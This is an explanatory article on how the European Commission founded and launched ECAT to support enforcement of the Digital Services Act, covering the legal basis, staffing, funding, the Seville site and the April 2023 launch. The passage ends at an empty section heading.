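# The founding and launch of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

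## Why the Commission wanted technical experts of its own

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is a unit of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. It belongs to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, and provides technical and scientific expertise for enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on the duties of online services. ECAT says in *About ECAT* (2026) that its staff inspect and test the algorithms of the largest platforms and search engines, and study the long-term effects of such systems.

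The need for such a unit came from the law. The older EU rules, in the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, left supervision to the country where a company had its seat and, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers* (2023), provided no mechanism for authorities to cooperate. The Commission proposed the DSA on 15 December 2020 (European Commission, *DSA enforcement*, 2023). The later dates come from the information service European Sources Online. The Council, where the national governments sit, settled its negotiating position on 25 November 2021, and the European Parliament settled its own on 20 January 2022. The two reached a deal on 23 April 2022. Parliament approved the text on 5 July and the Council on 4 October. They signed it on 19 October, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 27 October as Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 and entered into force on 16 November.

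### What the Act requires of the largest services

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places its heaviest duties on very large online platforms and very large online search engines, which are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It requires these services to complete a cycle of duties every year.

The process begins with designation under Article 33. The Commission formally designates a service as very large, normally based on user numbers that the company must report. If the Commission relies on other information, the company has ten working days to respond, but the Commission can proceed without a response. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. The Commission ends the designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

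Article 34 requires the company to assess the systemic risks of its service, meaning harms to society that can arise from the service's design or use. It must do this by the time the duties start, at least once a year after that, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Act lists four groups of risks: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being. For each, the company must consider the role of its recommender systems, the software that chooses and ranks what each user sees.

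Under Article 35, the company must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks it has found. The Act's examples include changing the recommender system and verifying users' ages.

An outside auditor also checks compliance once a year, at the company's expense (Article 37). The auditor must not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the preceding twelve months, audit it for more than ten consecutive years, or take a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain in writing why it will not.

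Under Article 40, the Commission or the Digital Services Coordinator (the national authority in charge of the DSA) of the country where the company has its seat can request whatever data it needs to check compliance. They can also require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Researchers vetted by a coordinator can also obtain data, but only to study systemic risks and the measures against them. A company can ask for changes to a researcher's request on the ground that it lacks the data or that handing them over would endanger security or trade secrets.

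Much of this cycle relies on documents that the company itself produces or pays for. It writes the risk assessment, chooses the countermeasures and hires the auditor. Only the access rules let anyone else examine more than these documents.

### A new job for the Commission

Article 56 makes the Commission the sole enforcer of these duties. It can start investigating before it opens a formal case. Under Article 67 it can require information from the company and from others who may have relevant knowledge, including the auditors. Under Article 69 its officials can enter the company's premises, copy records, seal rooms and demand explanations of IT systems and algorithms on the spot. If the company resists, the member state must help, through the police if necessary. Article 72 allows the Commission to order access to databases and algorithms for monitoring, and to appoint outside experts to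 assist it. At the end of a case it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Article 74). In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million for breaching the transparency rules, the news site PYMNTS reported.

It is somewhat debatable how new this was for the Commission. It had long inspected and fined companies under competition law, and in its questions and answers it likened the DSA powers to those. In *Sneak peek*, a blog post of 5 July 2022, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, described direct enforcement of internal market rules against private companies as a historic step. He added that the Commission was not starting from nothing, since its digital policy department, DG CONNECT, had worked for years with national telecoms regulators. But in *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act*,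 the technology lawyer Suzanne Vergnolle (2023) observed that the Commission does not commonly receive enforcement powers and had to build its capacity to investigate from the ground up.

It seems both accounts could be right, since the procedure was familiar but was being applied to something unfamiliar. Competition officials know how to search an office for contracts and emails. A recommender system is a different sort of evidence because its behaviour depends on data about millions of users, and engineers may alter it between one visit and the next.

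### One claim and what it takes to check it

Suppose a video platform writes in its risk assessment that its recommender system does not push harmful videos to minors. This subject is close to the Commission's actual work. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) counted 19 enforcement actions under the DSA between May and the autumn of 2025, which mainly focused on protecting minors.

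A regulator would first have to establish what the sentence means. It would need to know which videos the platform treated as harmful, whether people or software sorted them, and whether "minors" meant everyone under 18 or only those who had entered a truthful date of birth. It would also need a measure of "push", and an average is a poor one because it doesn't show how harmful recommendations are distributed. If a million minors each see 200 recommended videos a day and 0.5% of these are harmful, the system makes a million harmful recommendations a day. The platform could truthfully report 0.5% if each child gets one of them, but also if the system concentrates them on 10,000 children who once lingered on such a video. Each of those children would then get 100 a day, half of everything the system recommends to them.

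Analysts can do some testing from outside the platform. They can open accounts with the stated age of a 13-year-old, have them linger on certain videos, and compare the recommendations that follow with those given to accounts that differ only in age or in what they watched. This would probably expose a gross failure. But scripted accounts only imitate children, and a few hundred of them show little about how many real users have the same experience.

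The regulator needs material from inside the company for that: logs of what the system recommended to minors, the signals it uses, and the goal it optimises. The most useful records may be those of the platform's own experiments, in which engineers change the ranking for some users and compare them with the rest. This comparison can separate the effect of the recommender from that of a teenager's own searches. The Commission has the legal power to obtain all of this. Recital 96, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, mentions data on the accuracy, functioning and testing of recommender systems and, where appropriate, training data. But officials need to know that the experiments exist to request the records, and they need to understand the results to tell whether the company has left something out.

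The finding must then withstand a challenge, because the company has a right to be heard and can take the decision to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The analysts therefore need a documented method that others can repeat. The outside audit does only part of their work. Article 37 allows for elements that an auditor could not check, provided the report explains why. Someone at the Commission also has to judge whether a positive opinion rests on tests of the system or mostly on what the company's staff told the auditor.

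### The reasons the Commission gave

Breton published the post on the day Parliament approved the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, which deals with the market power of the largest technology firms. He argued that new obligations would be pointless without proper enforcement. The DSA, he wrote, would open the "black box" of the platforms' algorithms, and the regulator could inspect the algorithms directly if the information companies supplied fell short. The Commission needed more staff and specific expertise for this, "in particular in data science and algorithms". Breton expected over 100 full-time staff in DG CONNECT to work on the two laws, with fees from the supervised companies paying for part of the DSA work. Some of the new tasks required rarer skills, so he announced the centre, which DG CONNECT and the JRC would set up together to assist the enforcement teams.

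Research Professional News reported the plan as a way to help the EU enforce its new laws. But BusinessWorld's *EU lawmakers pass landmark tech rules, but enforcement a worry*, a report on the same vote, warned that regulators' limited resources could hamper enforcement, and put the Commission's task force at about 80. This criticism was already circulating, so Breton's post also served as a reply to it, and its more confident lines ("We are ready") can sensibly be read that way.

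A week later, on 12 July 2022, a joint task force of the JRC and DG CONNECT presented the plan to an expert group on electronic commerce. Its slides, the European Commission's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (2022), list four core challenges in holding algorithms to account. The task force gave little argument for them, but each is easy to connect to the Act.

Information asymmetry is the most obvious problem: the company knows how its system works and the regulator does not. Articles 40, 67, 69 and 72 address this with rights of access, but the invented case above suggests that these rights are of limited use without people who can use them. The task force presumably used "socio-technical complexity" to mean that software and human behaviour cause harm together, so reading the code is not enough. It wanted behavioural scientists, psychologists and sociologists to work alongside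 computer scientists on the centre's research.

The slides pair users' lack of agency with "unilateral design choices". A company alone decides what its feed optimises, and users can only accept the result or leave. Article 38 of the DSA gives users a little more say by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. The regulator has to judge whether a countermeasure is reasonable and effective, which requires some idea of the designs the company could have chosen but did not.

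The remaining challenge, an adapted capability for regulatory supervision, concerned the Commission rather than the platforms. It was also the one challenge the Commission could act on without waiting for anyone else.

Neither Breton nor the task force explained why so much of this expertise had to sit inside the Commission. The Act offered other options, and Vergnolle recommended one, an expert group of around 30 that would bring in independent specialists and civil society organisations. Still, some of the Act's provisions suggest reasons for having in-house staff. Vetted researchers must commit to publishing their results, which is hard to reconcile with a confidential investigation. Companies pay the auditors who examine them. Outside experts can join a particular inquiry under Article 72, but the Commission would need someone to choose them and check their work. Outside help and a permanent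 team therefore seem complementary, and the task force's own plan for the centre included fellows and external experts.

### Whether the Act created the centre

Some accounts trace the centre directly to the DSA, including Digital Policy Alert's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency was established under Digital Services Act* and Digital Watch's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) Inaugurated in Seville*. The second links the centre to audits that the DSA mandates, which readers could also confuse with the yearly audits by outside firms under Article 37.

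The text of the law supports a weaker claim. Article 64 requires the Commission to "develop Union expertise and capabilities", in cooperation with the national coordinators and their joint advisory board, and where appropriate by borrowing staff from the member states. It prescribes no particular body and mentions neither ECAT nor the JRC. Recital 137 comes closest, but it only allows the Commission to draw on "relevant expert bodies, as well as centres of excellence", and it names no centre. When the European Parliament and Council wanted a new body, they wrote it into the law. Article 61 states that the European Board for Digital Services "is established", and Article 64 has no such sentence. Vergnolle also based the proposal for an expert group on Article 64 and Recital 137.

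The timing supports the same conclusion, since Breton announced the centre three months before the Council approved the Act. During the months of preparation, the Commission likewise wrote on AI Watch's page *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT)* that it was setting up the centre to support its own supervisory role.

ECAT is therefore one way the Commission has chosen to meet a duty that the DSA imposes in general terms. The powers to demand data, inspect and fine belong to the Commission, and the centre's staff can help use them only on the Commission's behalf. The Commission could apparently also reorganise or even close the centre without any change to the DSA, as long as it kept up the expertise that Article 64 requires.

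## How the centre was set up in Seville, Ispra and Brussels

The Commission set up ECAT within its Joint Research Centre (JRC), which began as a nuclear research body under the Euratom Treaty of 1957 and, according to the European Commission, now supports almost all areas of EU policy. The Spanish finance ministry's press release *Montero defiende la importancia del respaldo científico* (2025) lists six JRC sites in five countries: Brussels and Geel in Belgium, Ispra in Italy, Karlsruhe in Germany, Petten in the Netherlands and Seville in Spain. The JRC's scientists provide evidence to the Commission departments that write and enforce the rules. The JRC gave the new centre existing offices and, more usefully, researchers who already worked on artificial intelligence.

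### From a project to a unit

At first ECAT did not have its own unit. After Breton's announcement in July 2022, the European Commission advertised posts at the centre under the Digital Economy unit (JRC.B.6), headed by Carlos Torrecilla Salinas. The unit belonged to the Growth and Innovation directorate (JRC.B) under Mikel Landabaso. According to *Seville Opens European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency Headquarters*, an article by Spain's investment promotion agency, Invest in Spain, this arrangement was temporary and the centre would move to a new digital directorate in 2023.

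ECAT is now a unit in its own right, JRC.T.3. *Data Intelligence for Policy (JRC.T.5)*, an entry in the official EU directory, EU Whoiswho, places the T units in the Digital Transformation, AI and Data directorate, under a deputy director-general of the JRC. ECAT's head is a middle manager with several layers of hierarchy above him, although the word "centre" may suggest an institute with its own board and budget.

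That head is Alberto Pena Fernández, who took up the post on 1 May 2023, about two weeks after the launch. Periódico Avenida reported that he is a systems engineer from the University of Valladolid with 34 years of experience in the private sector and the Commission, where he had held management posts since 2010. *Alberto Pena*, a biography on the website of the Brussels think tank CERRE, also describes a career in information technology rather than in research on algorithms. The JRC seems to have wanted an experienced Commission manager and to have left the science to his staff. The centre still presented him as its head in August 2026.

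The centre was set up slightly later than planned. The Commission had intended to establish it in the second half of 2022 and have it fully operational in the first quarter of 2023. The delay left little time to prepare, because the Commission designated the first 19 very large services on 25 April 2023 and their duties began four months later. Pena had been in the job for less than four months by then.

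### Who employs the scientists and who runs the cases

The JRC employs ECAT's staff, and DG CONNECT is something like their client, since it runs the investigations in which they take part. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), the first of its yearly reports on what DSA enforcement costs, the two departments signed a service level agreement and an administrative agreement on risk assessment and algorithmic expertise.

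When working on a case, the scientists join a team with DG CONNECT's legal and policy experts. They can deal directly with the platform's technical departments but have to follow strict rules on handling the case. Pena told Periódico Avenida that if his staff found something wrong, they would build the case with scientific methods and present it to the authorities. He described the Court of Justice as the body that could punish the platform, though the Commission imposes fines.

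The Commission also has technical experts on platforms outside ECAT. DG CONNECT finished reorganising its DSA staff in June 2023 and now has three enforcement units in one directorate. One supervises the very large services, another handles coordination and relations with the member states, and a third provides technological and economic expertise. DG CONNECT has also hired data scientists. The Commission's cost reports do not explain how that third unit and ECAT divide their work. Presumably DG CONNECT's staff handle the daily technical questions of a case and turn to the JRC for experiments and longer studies, but their work may well overlap in practice.

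### Recruitment

The Commission announced the centre on 22 November 2022, six days after the Act entered into force, and opened a recruitment campaign that ran until 9 January 2023. Ten researchers from AI Watch, the JRC's artificial intelligence observatory in Seville, would be the first to join, in January, according to Invest in Spain. The JRC was looking for about twenty more people, including data experts, algorithm designers and algorithm auditors. DG CONNECT was recruiting lawyers for its own DSA team at the same time (Law Society Gazette, *European Commission to set up algorithmic transparency unit*, 2022).

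Innovation Origins put the planned total at 30 staff and raised the concern that such people would be hard to find in a tight labour market. A Commission official was unconcerned because the jobs had "high social relevance". That may attract some applicants, but the pay is modest by the standards of the companies ECAT examines. A later advertisement for a data scientist at the centre, copied in EU Bubble Jobs' *Joint Research Centre is hiring a Scientific Project Officer*, lists a salary of €4,449 to €6,444 a month.

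The Commission also asked member states to second five national experts for inspections, initially for two years. Candidates needed practical experience with systems such as recommender or moderation algorithms, and either a doctorate or two years of relevant research. The Commission also valued experience in reviewing source code, collecting large-scale data from platforms and inspecting premises. Candidates had to apply through their country's diplomatic mission to the EU, and their employers would keep paying their salaries during the secondment. The Joint Research Centre's *Seconded National Experts*, a separate notice for research posts, set a deadline of 18 January 2023 for Austrian candidates.

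Secondment lets the Commission quickly obtain skills it lacks, and some of these experts might come from national regulators that do similar work. But an investigation of a large platform can last longer than two years, so a seconded expert may go home before the Commission decides the case.

By May 2025 the centre had 37 staff of 11 nationalities, according to *Aportación científica a las políticas europeas*, the slides for a talk in Toledo (Pena Fernández, 2025). It is unclear whether the planned staff of 30 included the seconded experts. If it did, the centre was almost a quarter larger than planned, but if the five inspectors were additional, it had only two more staff than the planned 35.

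ECAT's August 2026 description of itself gives no newer figure. The centre was still recruiting that year. The Joint Research Centre's *Open vacancy for researcher in trustworthy AI* (2026) was for a post in Seville working on AI, recommender systems and the protection of minors. The post could equally have been a replacement, so the vacancy is little evidence of the centre's size.

The rest of the Commission's DSA staff grew much faster. The Commission put the working time for supervisory tasks that platforms' fees can cover at about 36 full-time posts from November 2022 to the end of 2023, 81 for 2024 and 138 for 2025. These figures apparently exclude ECAT, whose costs the Commission lists separately. Of the 80 people it recruited for DSA work in 2025, 54 went to DG CONNECT and 26 to the Commission's offices in the member states. ECAT has therefore gone from a large part of the enforcement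 effort to a fairly small one, at least by headcount.

### Who pays for the centre

Under Article 43 of the DSA, very large platforms and search engines pay the Commission an annual fee for their supervision. The Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and collects the money in advance. Some of this money has gone to ECAT, though this was not the original plan.

The EU budget covered all costs up to the end of 2023, including €15.03 million that the Commission spent on agreements between its departments, among them the two between DG CONNECT and the JRC. The Commission left ECAT out when it calculated the first fees because the centre already had provisional funding until 2025 from other sources, in particular the EU's Digital Europe Programme, according to the European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2023).

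According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), the fees paid for €7 million of technical and scientific support from ECAT for investigations and enforcement policy in 2024. This was about 15% of all spending covered by the fees. Slow recruitment left staff costs €6.8 million below the estimate, while operating costs were €7.3 million above it. The saving on staff nearly equalled the amount spent on ECAT, though the Commission does not connect the two figures.

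The amount fell to €1 million in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). This cannot have been the centre's whole budget. At the Commission's average rates for that year, 37 people would cost about €4.7 million if all were contract staff and €8.8 million if all were permanent officials. The rest of the money probably came from the JRC's own budget or from earlier agreements. The Commission gives no reason for the drop. It may reflect the timing of payments, since one large transfer in 2024 could also have covered work in later years.

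Fee money leaves ECAT more independent of the platforms than the outside auditors, whom the platforms choose and pay themselves. A platform owes the fee whether or not it likes the results, and the Commission decides how to spend it. By March 2026, the companies behind Facebook and Instagram, TikTok, Google's services, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat had brought eleven court cases over the Commission's decisions on the fees. A defeat for the Commission could affect ECAT if it left DG CONNECT with less money for outside support.

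### The three sites and the choice of Seville

ECAT's management and most of its staff are in Seville, and the rest work in Ispra and Brussels. Mangin wrongly placed the whole centre in Brussels in *European Commission announces creation of European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency for DSA*, a report for the news agency Agence Europe.

Each site's role is harder to establish. The Commission offered both the inspection posts and the research posts for seconded experts in "Ispra or Sevilla", so it does not seem to have divided those two kinds of work between the cities. Neither its vacancy notices nor Pena's slides list a speciality for any site. Brussels has the practical advantage of being where DG CONNECT's enforcement staff and many of the platforms' lobbyists and lawyers work. ECAT's staff there may mainly act as a link to DG CONNECT, but that is a guess.

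Landabaso attributed DG CONNECT's choice of Seville to the work of the Digital Economy unit under Torrecilla. He was praising a unit in his own directorate, so his explanation should be treated with some caution. But Pena, who arrived later and had less of a stake in the decision, gave a similar account. He told Periódico Avenida that people in Seville had been analysing artificial intelligence for quite some time and that there was a base of knowledge to build on. He added that the Commission saw an opportunity to work with the local authorities, who wanted to develop a technology hub in the area.

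These explanations are compatible, and the transfer of the AI Watch researchers supports the part about expertise. The ten researchers already lived and worked in Seville and would make up a third of the planned staff, so putting the centre elsewhere would have meant moving them or starting with fewer people.

Spain has supported the JRC's presence in Seville since long before ECAT. On 15 April 1994 it signed an agreement to house a JRC institute for technology forecasting there, and provided offices in the World Trade Center building on the island of La Cartuja. The JRC has outgrown those offices, and a new building on the same island is due to open in 2027. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, attended the laying of its foundation stone in June 2025. The city is lending the land for free for 75 years, and the Spanish government will make an annual contribution. This recent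 support is for the JRC as a whole and was announced well after the Commission chose Seville for ECAT, so it is weak evidence of why the Commission chose the city.

In July 2025 Óscar López, Spain's minister for digital transformation, visited the site and promised closer cooperation with the JRC on algorithmic transparency. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno refuerza la cooperación con la Comisión Europea* (2025), this could include research projects, exchanges of specialised staff and shared technological resources.

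### Whether the centre should be inside the Commission

The placement makes it much easier for ECAT to work on confidential cases. Commission staff can handle a platform's source code and internal data under the institution's secrecy rules, and seconded experts accept duties of confidentiality and loyalty and must avoid conflicts of interest. Staff and experts can also follow a case as it develops. If the first set of data from a platform proves useless, the people who found this out can help DG CONNECT write the next request. A university laboratory could do some of this under contract, but more slowly.

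The drawback is that ECAT produces evidence for the same institution that decides the case. The JRC describes its evidence as independent, and its scientists do answer to a different director-general from DG CONNECT's case handlers. This offers some protection against a case handler who wants a particular result, but less against pressure from above, since both departments serve the same commissioners and DG CONNECT pays for part of the centre's work. If ECAT found a serious problem and the Commission chose to do nothing, there might be no decision to challenge in court, and outsiders might never learn of the finding.

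Political pressure of this kind is the main concern in *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels. The United States has demanded concessions on digital rules in exchange for lower steel tariffs. Bruegel fears that the Commission will give way, or that it will use the rules to punish foreign competitors. Bruegel wants an independent agency to take over enforcing the DSA for the largest services.

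Bruegel supports this with a simple game. Suppose enforcement brings the EU a benefit *B* and the US a smaller loss *L*, and a trade war would harm the EU by more than *B*. If the US convincingly threatens to impose tariffs whenever the EU enforces its rules, the EU backs down, because enforcing would leave it worse off than doing nothing. If an agency that the Commission cannot stop enforces the law instead, the threat can no longer prevent enforcement. The US would then lose *L* with or without tariffs, and imposing them would only add the losses from a trade war, so Bruegel expects the US to give them up eventually.

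The argument relies on the US being prepared to hurt itself to carry out the threat in the first situation, but eventually stopping in the second. This is possible, since there is less point in punishing someone who cannot give in. But the US might not believe that the EU is powerless. Governments and the European Parliament could still amend the DSA or cut back the agency, and the pressure might move to them. Bruegel mentions that the US State Department threatened Britain in January 2026 after Ofcom, an independent regulator, opened an investigation into X, though Bruegel regards that threat as empty.

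The proposed agency would be modelled on the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority. It would have its own board and would investigate and fine platforms, while the Commission could keep the power to designate services. Bruegel estimates that it would need 200 to 250 staff and suggests forming it from DG CONNECT's DSA team and ECAT. Some JRC experts made a similar move when they went to Finland to help set up the European Chemicals Agency.

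There are good reasons to keep enforcement at the Commission. Bruegel acknowledges that there is no evidence so far that the Commission has enforced the DSA incorrectly, although improper inaction is hard to prove. Officials who handle cases also learn things that help them draft better laws, and a separate agency might lose that influence on legislation. Bruegel considers this a minor problem for the DSA because it does not expect the text to change soon. Setting up the agency would take three or four years and require amending the DSA, which would give the law's opponents a chance to weaken it.

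The Meroni doctrine, set out in a 1958 court ruling, is also a legal obstacle because it prevents the Commission from handing broad discretionary powers to an outside body. The Court relaxed this in 2014, and agencies may now exercise some discretion if the law sets clear conditions and judges can review the result. Running tests and inspecting data would probably satisfy those conditions. Deciding whether a platform has done enough about a systemic risk involves more judgement and is one of the central tasks under the DSA. Bruegel responds that the Commission's guidelines are gradually reducing the amount of judgement required.

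Bruegel's argument is mainly about who decides to open a case or impose a fine. It gives no example of the Commission distorting ECAT's technical findings, and moving the scientists would not by itself improve their tests. Pena's slides show that ECAT supports the EU's AI Act as well as the DSA, including by advising on technical standards. Bruegel wants the Commission to keep enforcing the AI Act, partly so that it does not lose critical expertise. If ECAT moved to the new agency, the Commission would have to share ECAT's scientists or recruit others for its AI Act work.

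## The launch in Seville on 18 April 2023

The JRC presented ECAT to the public on Tuesday 18 April 2023, at an event in Seville that it also broadcast online. The Commission had announced the centre nine months earlier and had been recruiting for it since November, so the launch was mostly ceremonial.

### The programme

ERA Portal Austria's *Presentation European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (2023) lists the venue as Las Setas, a huge wooden canopy over a square in the old city, and the time as 11:00 to 13:30. An earlier notice, the Czech Academy of Sciences' *Introducing the European Center for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT)* (2023), gives the end time as 13:15. The Commission's own announcement mentions only Seville, so the Austrian listing is the only source here for the venue, though it is plausible. ECAT's offices are in a 1990s EU building just outside the old city, according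 to FedScoop, a news site about government technology.

The news site IEU Monitoring published a copy of the agenda. The organisers planned to show several short videos about the centre's creation and mission, between speeches on the political background. Scientists from the JRC and from partner research centres in other member states would then display their work. The European Commission also promised a video message from Breton and live demonstrations, which it described as a "preliminary showcase" of the centre's potential.

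That wording suggests prototypes rather than finished tools. The Commission had not yet designated any service as very large, so it could not have used its DSA powers to obtain a platform's internal data for the launch. The scientists presumably worked with public data, scripted accounts or systems they had built.

A workshop for in-person attendees followed, where outside experts could present their projects and meet the ECAT team. It lasted two days, according to *Big Tech algorithms are now under close observation*, an article by SwissCore, the Swiss research community's liaison office in Brussels. SwissCore described the workshop as the beginning of an international network that would include member states, researchers, independent auditors, companies and civil society.

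Some of these partners were in a delicate position because ECAT's staff would soon be helping the Commission judge the largest companies' risk assessments and their auditors' reports. The staff had good reason to talk to both the companies and the auditors, but a company could also use such a workshop to learn how the regulator intended to test it. SwissCore does not list the participants, so it is unclear whether any of the large platforms sent someone.

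### The speakers

The agenda listed eight named speakers and an unnamed representative of the Andalusian regional government. The speakers included Stephen Quest, director-general of the JRC, Roberto Viola, director-general of DG CONNECT, and Gerard de Graaf, the EU's senior digital envoy to the United States and head of its San Francisco office. De Graaf's post was relevant because 16 of the 19 services that the Commission designated a week later belonged to American companies or, in Wikipedia's case, to an American foundation. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitisation and artificial intelligence, and Antonio Muñoz, the mayor of Seville, were to speak for the hosts.

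The organisers also invited three people from outside government departments. Rumman Chowdhury had directed Twitter's team for ethics, transparency and accountability, which examined the platform's own algorithms. By the launch, Chowdhury headed Parity Consulting and was a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. Francesca Bria was president of the Italian National Innovation Fund and worked on European digital policy. Krishna Gummadi came from the European Lab for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of machine learning researchers.

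The Commission said the event would bring together industry, civil society, academics and officials, but nobody on the list represented a platform or a campaigning organisation. Representatives of industry and civil society may have been in the audience or at the workshop.

It is not certain that everyone on the agenda spoke. BayFOR's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023), a notice by a Bavarian research funding office, appeared on the day of the launch and linked to a recording. But BayFOR took its description of the event largely from the Commission's announcement, and neither BayFOR nor SwissCore named any speakers. Artigas's department posted a message on Twitter that day, which the blog Super Punch (2023) reproduced. The department congratulated the Commission and thanked it for choosing Spain for a centre that the department considered fundamental to implementing the DSA.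 The message does not establish whether Artigas was on stage.

### Mistakes in the coverage

Some accounts give the wrong date for the inauguration, probably because the European Commission announced it a day early. The law firm Perkins Coie, for example, put it on 17 April in *European Regulators Advance Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2023). IEU Monitoring (2023) carried a short notice from Brussels, dated 17 April, about an inauguration "tomorrow", and the Commission's longer press release originally opened with the same word. The Commission changed it to "today" in the version of 18 April but left the date of 17 April under the commissioners' statements. Agence Europe's *European Commission to inaugurate European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency on Tuesday* (2023), a brief published on 17 April, has the correct date.

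The privacy professionals' association IAPP made a more misleading mistake. *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency opens* (2023) described ECAT's members as including representatives of EU institutions, academia, civil society and industry, but these were the groups the Commission had invited to the event. If they had been members of the centre, the platforms could have been represented in the body that examines them. The Commission described the team as data scientists, AI experts, social scientists and legal experts.

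### What the three commissioners promised

The European Commission published statements by three commissioners with the announcement. The commissioners agreed that the centre was important but gave different reasons, which roughly matched their portfolios.

Margrethe Vestager, the executive vice-president responsible for digital policy as a whole, wrote that ECAT's team would "look under the hood" of the largest services and see how their algorithms contribute to the spread of illegal and harmful content, to which "too many Europeans" had been exposed. This assumes that the algorithms do contribute, which is a reasonable suspicion, but the Commission has to prove it separately for each service. Vestager also treated illegal and harmful content as one problem, although they are rather different problems for an investigator. National or EU law determines whether a post is illegal. Much harmful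 material is lawful, and the question then is whether the platform has done enough about the risk it creates.

Breton focused on the Commission's own ability to supervise the companies. He returned to the "black box" of his blog post from the previous summer, saying that the DSA supplied the legal tools for opening it and ECAT would supply the technical expertise. His statement is the most cautious of the three and probably the most accurate, since it gives the centre only a supporting role. He did not promise that users would see any particular change.

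Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for research, whose portfolio included the JRC, wrote that the DSA was opening the data of the largest services to researchers for the first time, and that ECAT would "foster the creation of a worldwide research community". The claim about data was somewhat premature. The Commission began asking for views on how researchers' access should work only on 25 April, and it accepted comments until 25 May before drafting the detailed rules. The national coordinators who vet researchers did not have to be in place until February 2024. In the meantime, the most researchers could expect was easier access to data that were already public.

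Gabriel's aim is also slightly at odds with Breton's because investigations are confidential. ECAT can publish a general testing method without naming the platform its staff tested with it. But the same small team has to divide its time between research and casework, and none of the commissioners indicated which would take priority if the two conflicted.

### A launch before the rules applied

Online platforms and search engines had to publish their numbers of monthly users in the EU by 17 February 2023. At the time of the launch, two months later, the Commission was still checking these figures. It designated the first 17 very large platforms and two very large search engines on 25 April. The Commission's press release of that day lists them:

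- **Social networks and video:** Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube
- **Shopping, travel and app stores:** AliExpress, Amazon Store, Apple's App Store, Booking.com, Google Play, Google Shopping and Zalando
- **Reference and maps:** Wikipedia and Google Maps
- **Search engines:** Bing and Google Search

The Commission had to decide how to count users for the threshold of 45 million. Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, had published two figures. According to Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations*, the Commission considered the larger one closer to its own method, which brought the company within the rules. An official told the agency that the Commission was still trying to understand how some other platforms had calculated their figures, and expected to add more services, including pornography sites.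 It later did so, and FedScoop mentions Pornhub as one of the services under supervision.

The officials also explained that WhatsApp was not on the list because the Commission regarded it as a messaging service, whereas it regarded Snapchat as mainly a social network that also offers messaging. An official said that the EU's planned AI law was more likely to cover systems such as ChatGPT, but that the DSA would apply where a company combined one with a designated service such as Bing. Pena, who became ECAT's head the following week, said much the same in his interview with Periódico Avenida. ECAT's work could therefore extend to chatbots even though the Commission had not designated any.

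The companies' duties therefore began in late August. Their first risk assessments were also due then, but the companies could wait up to another year to publish them. Until they did, ECAT's scientists would be able to read assessments that outside researchers could not.

ECAT opened a week before the Commission designated any company and about four months before the special duties applied. This order was sensible because a centre that opened in September would have faced 19 risk assessments while still assembling its team. Even the planned staff of 30 would have meant fewer than two people per service, and SwissCore reported that the centre would reach its full size of 30 to 40 only at the end of the year.

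The early opening had limited practical benefit, however, because the scientists could prepare methods and try them on public data but did not yet have access to the platforms' internal records. The Commission could still ask companies questions informally. One official told Agence Europe that the Commission was paying particular attention to how platforms protected minors and would now seek more information about it. Pena expected ECAT to analyse the risk assessments once they arrived and to audit a platform's algorithms if necessary.

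### Reactions at the time

The launch attracted polite interest but little scrutiny. Perkins Coie included it in a short survey of European regulators' activity on AI, and BayFOR overstated the centre's powers by saying its primary task was to enforce the DSA. Neither they nor SwissCore quoted an outside researcher, a platform or a campaigner. Most of their content came from the Commission's announcement, so the articles are evidence that the news spread, but not that independent observers approved of the centre.

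The lack of criticism is not very informative either, because ECAT had not examined a designated platform and critics had only the Commission's plans to assess. The press had raised concerns about limited resources when Parliament approved the DSA. Those concerns were still relevant, but they were about enforcement as a whole.

Researchers abroad showed some early interest. In June, Dela Cruz (2023) reported in *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency hosts collaborative workshop with ADM+S* that ECAT had held a workshop in Seville with an Australian centre that researches automated decision-making. The two groups discussed working together to analyse transparency, assess risks and propose better practices. One workshop falls far short of Gabriel's worldwide community, but this one included researchers from a country where the DSA does not apply.

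## The stated mission and what the centre has done since

The plan of July 2022 gave ECAT three tasks: technical support for enforcement, scientific research and foresight, and building a network of experts. The European Commission still listed all three on 31 August 2026, but some details had changed. In 2022 technical support included analysing the platforms' transparency reports, risk assessments and audits. The 2026 list starts with inspections of algorithmic systems and omits those documents. The centre probably still reads them, because Pena Fernández included the analysis of systemic risks in the centre's DSA work in 2025. The research task now has a stated focus on recommender systems and information retrieval, the techniques behind search engines.

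### The path of a case

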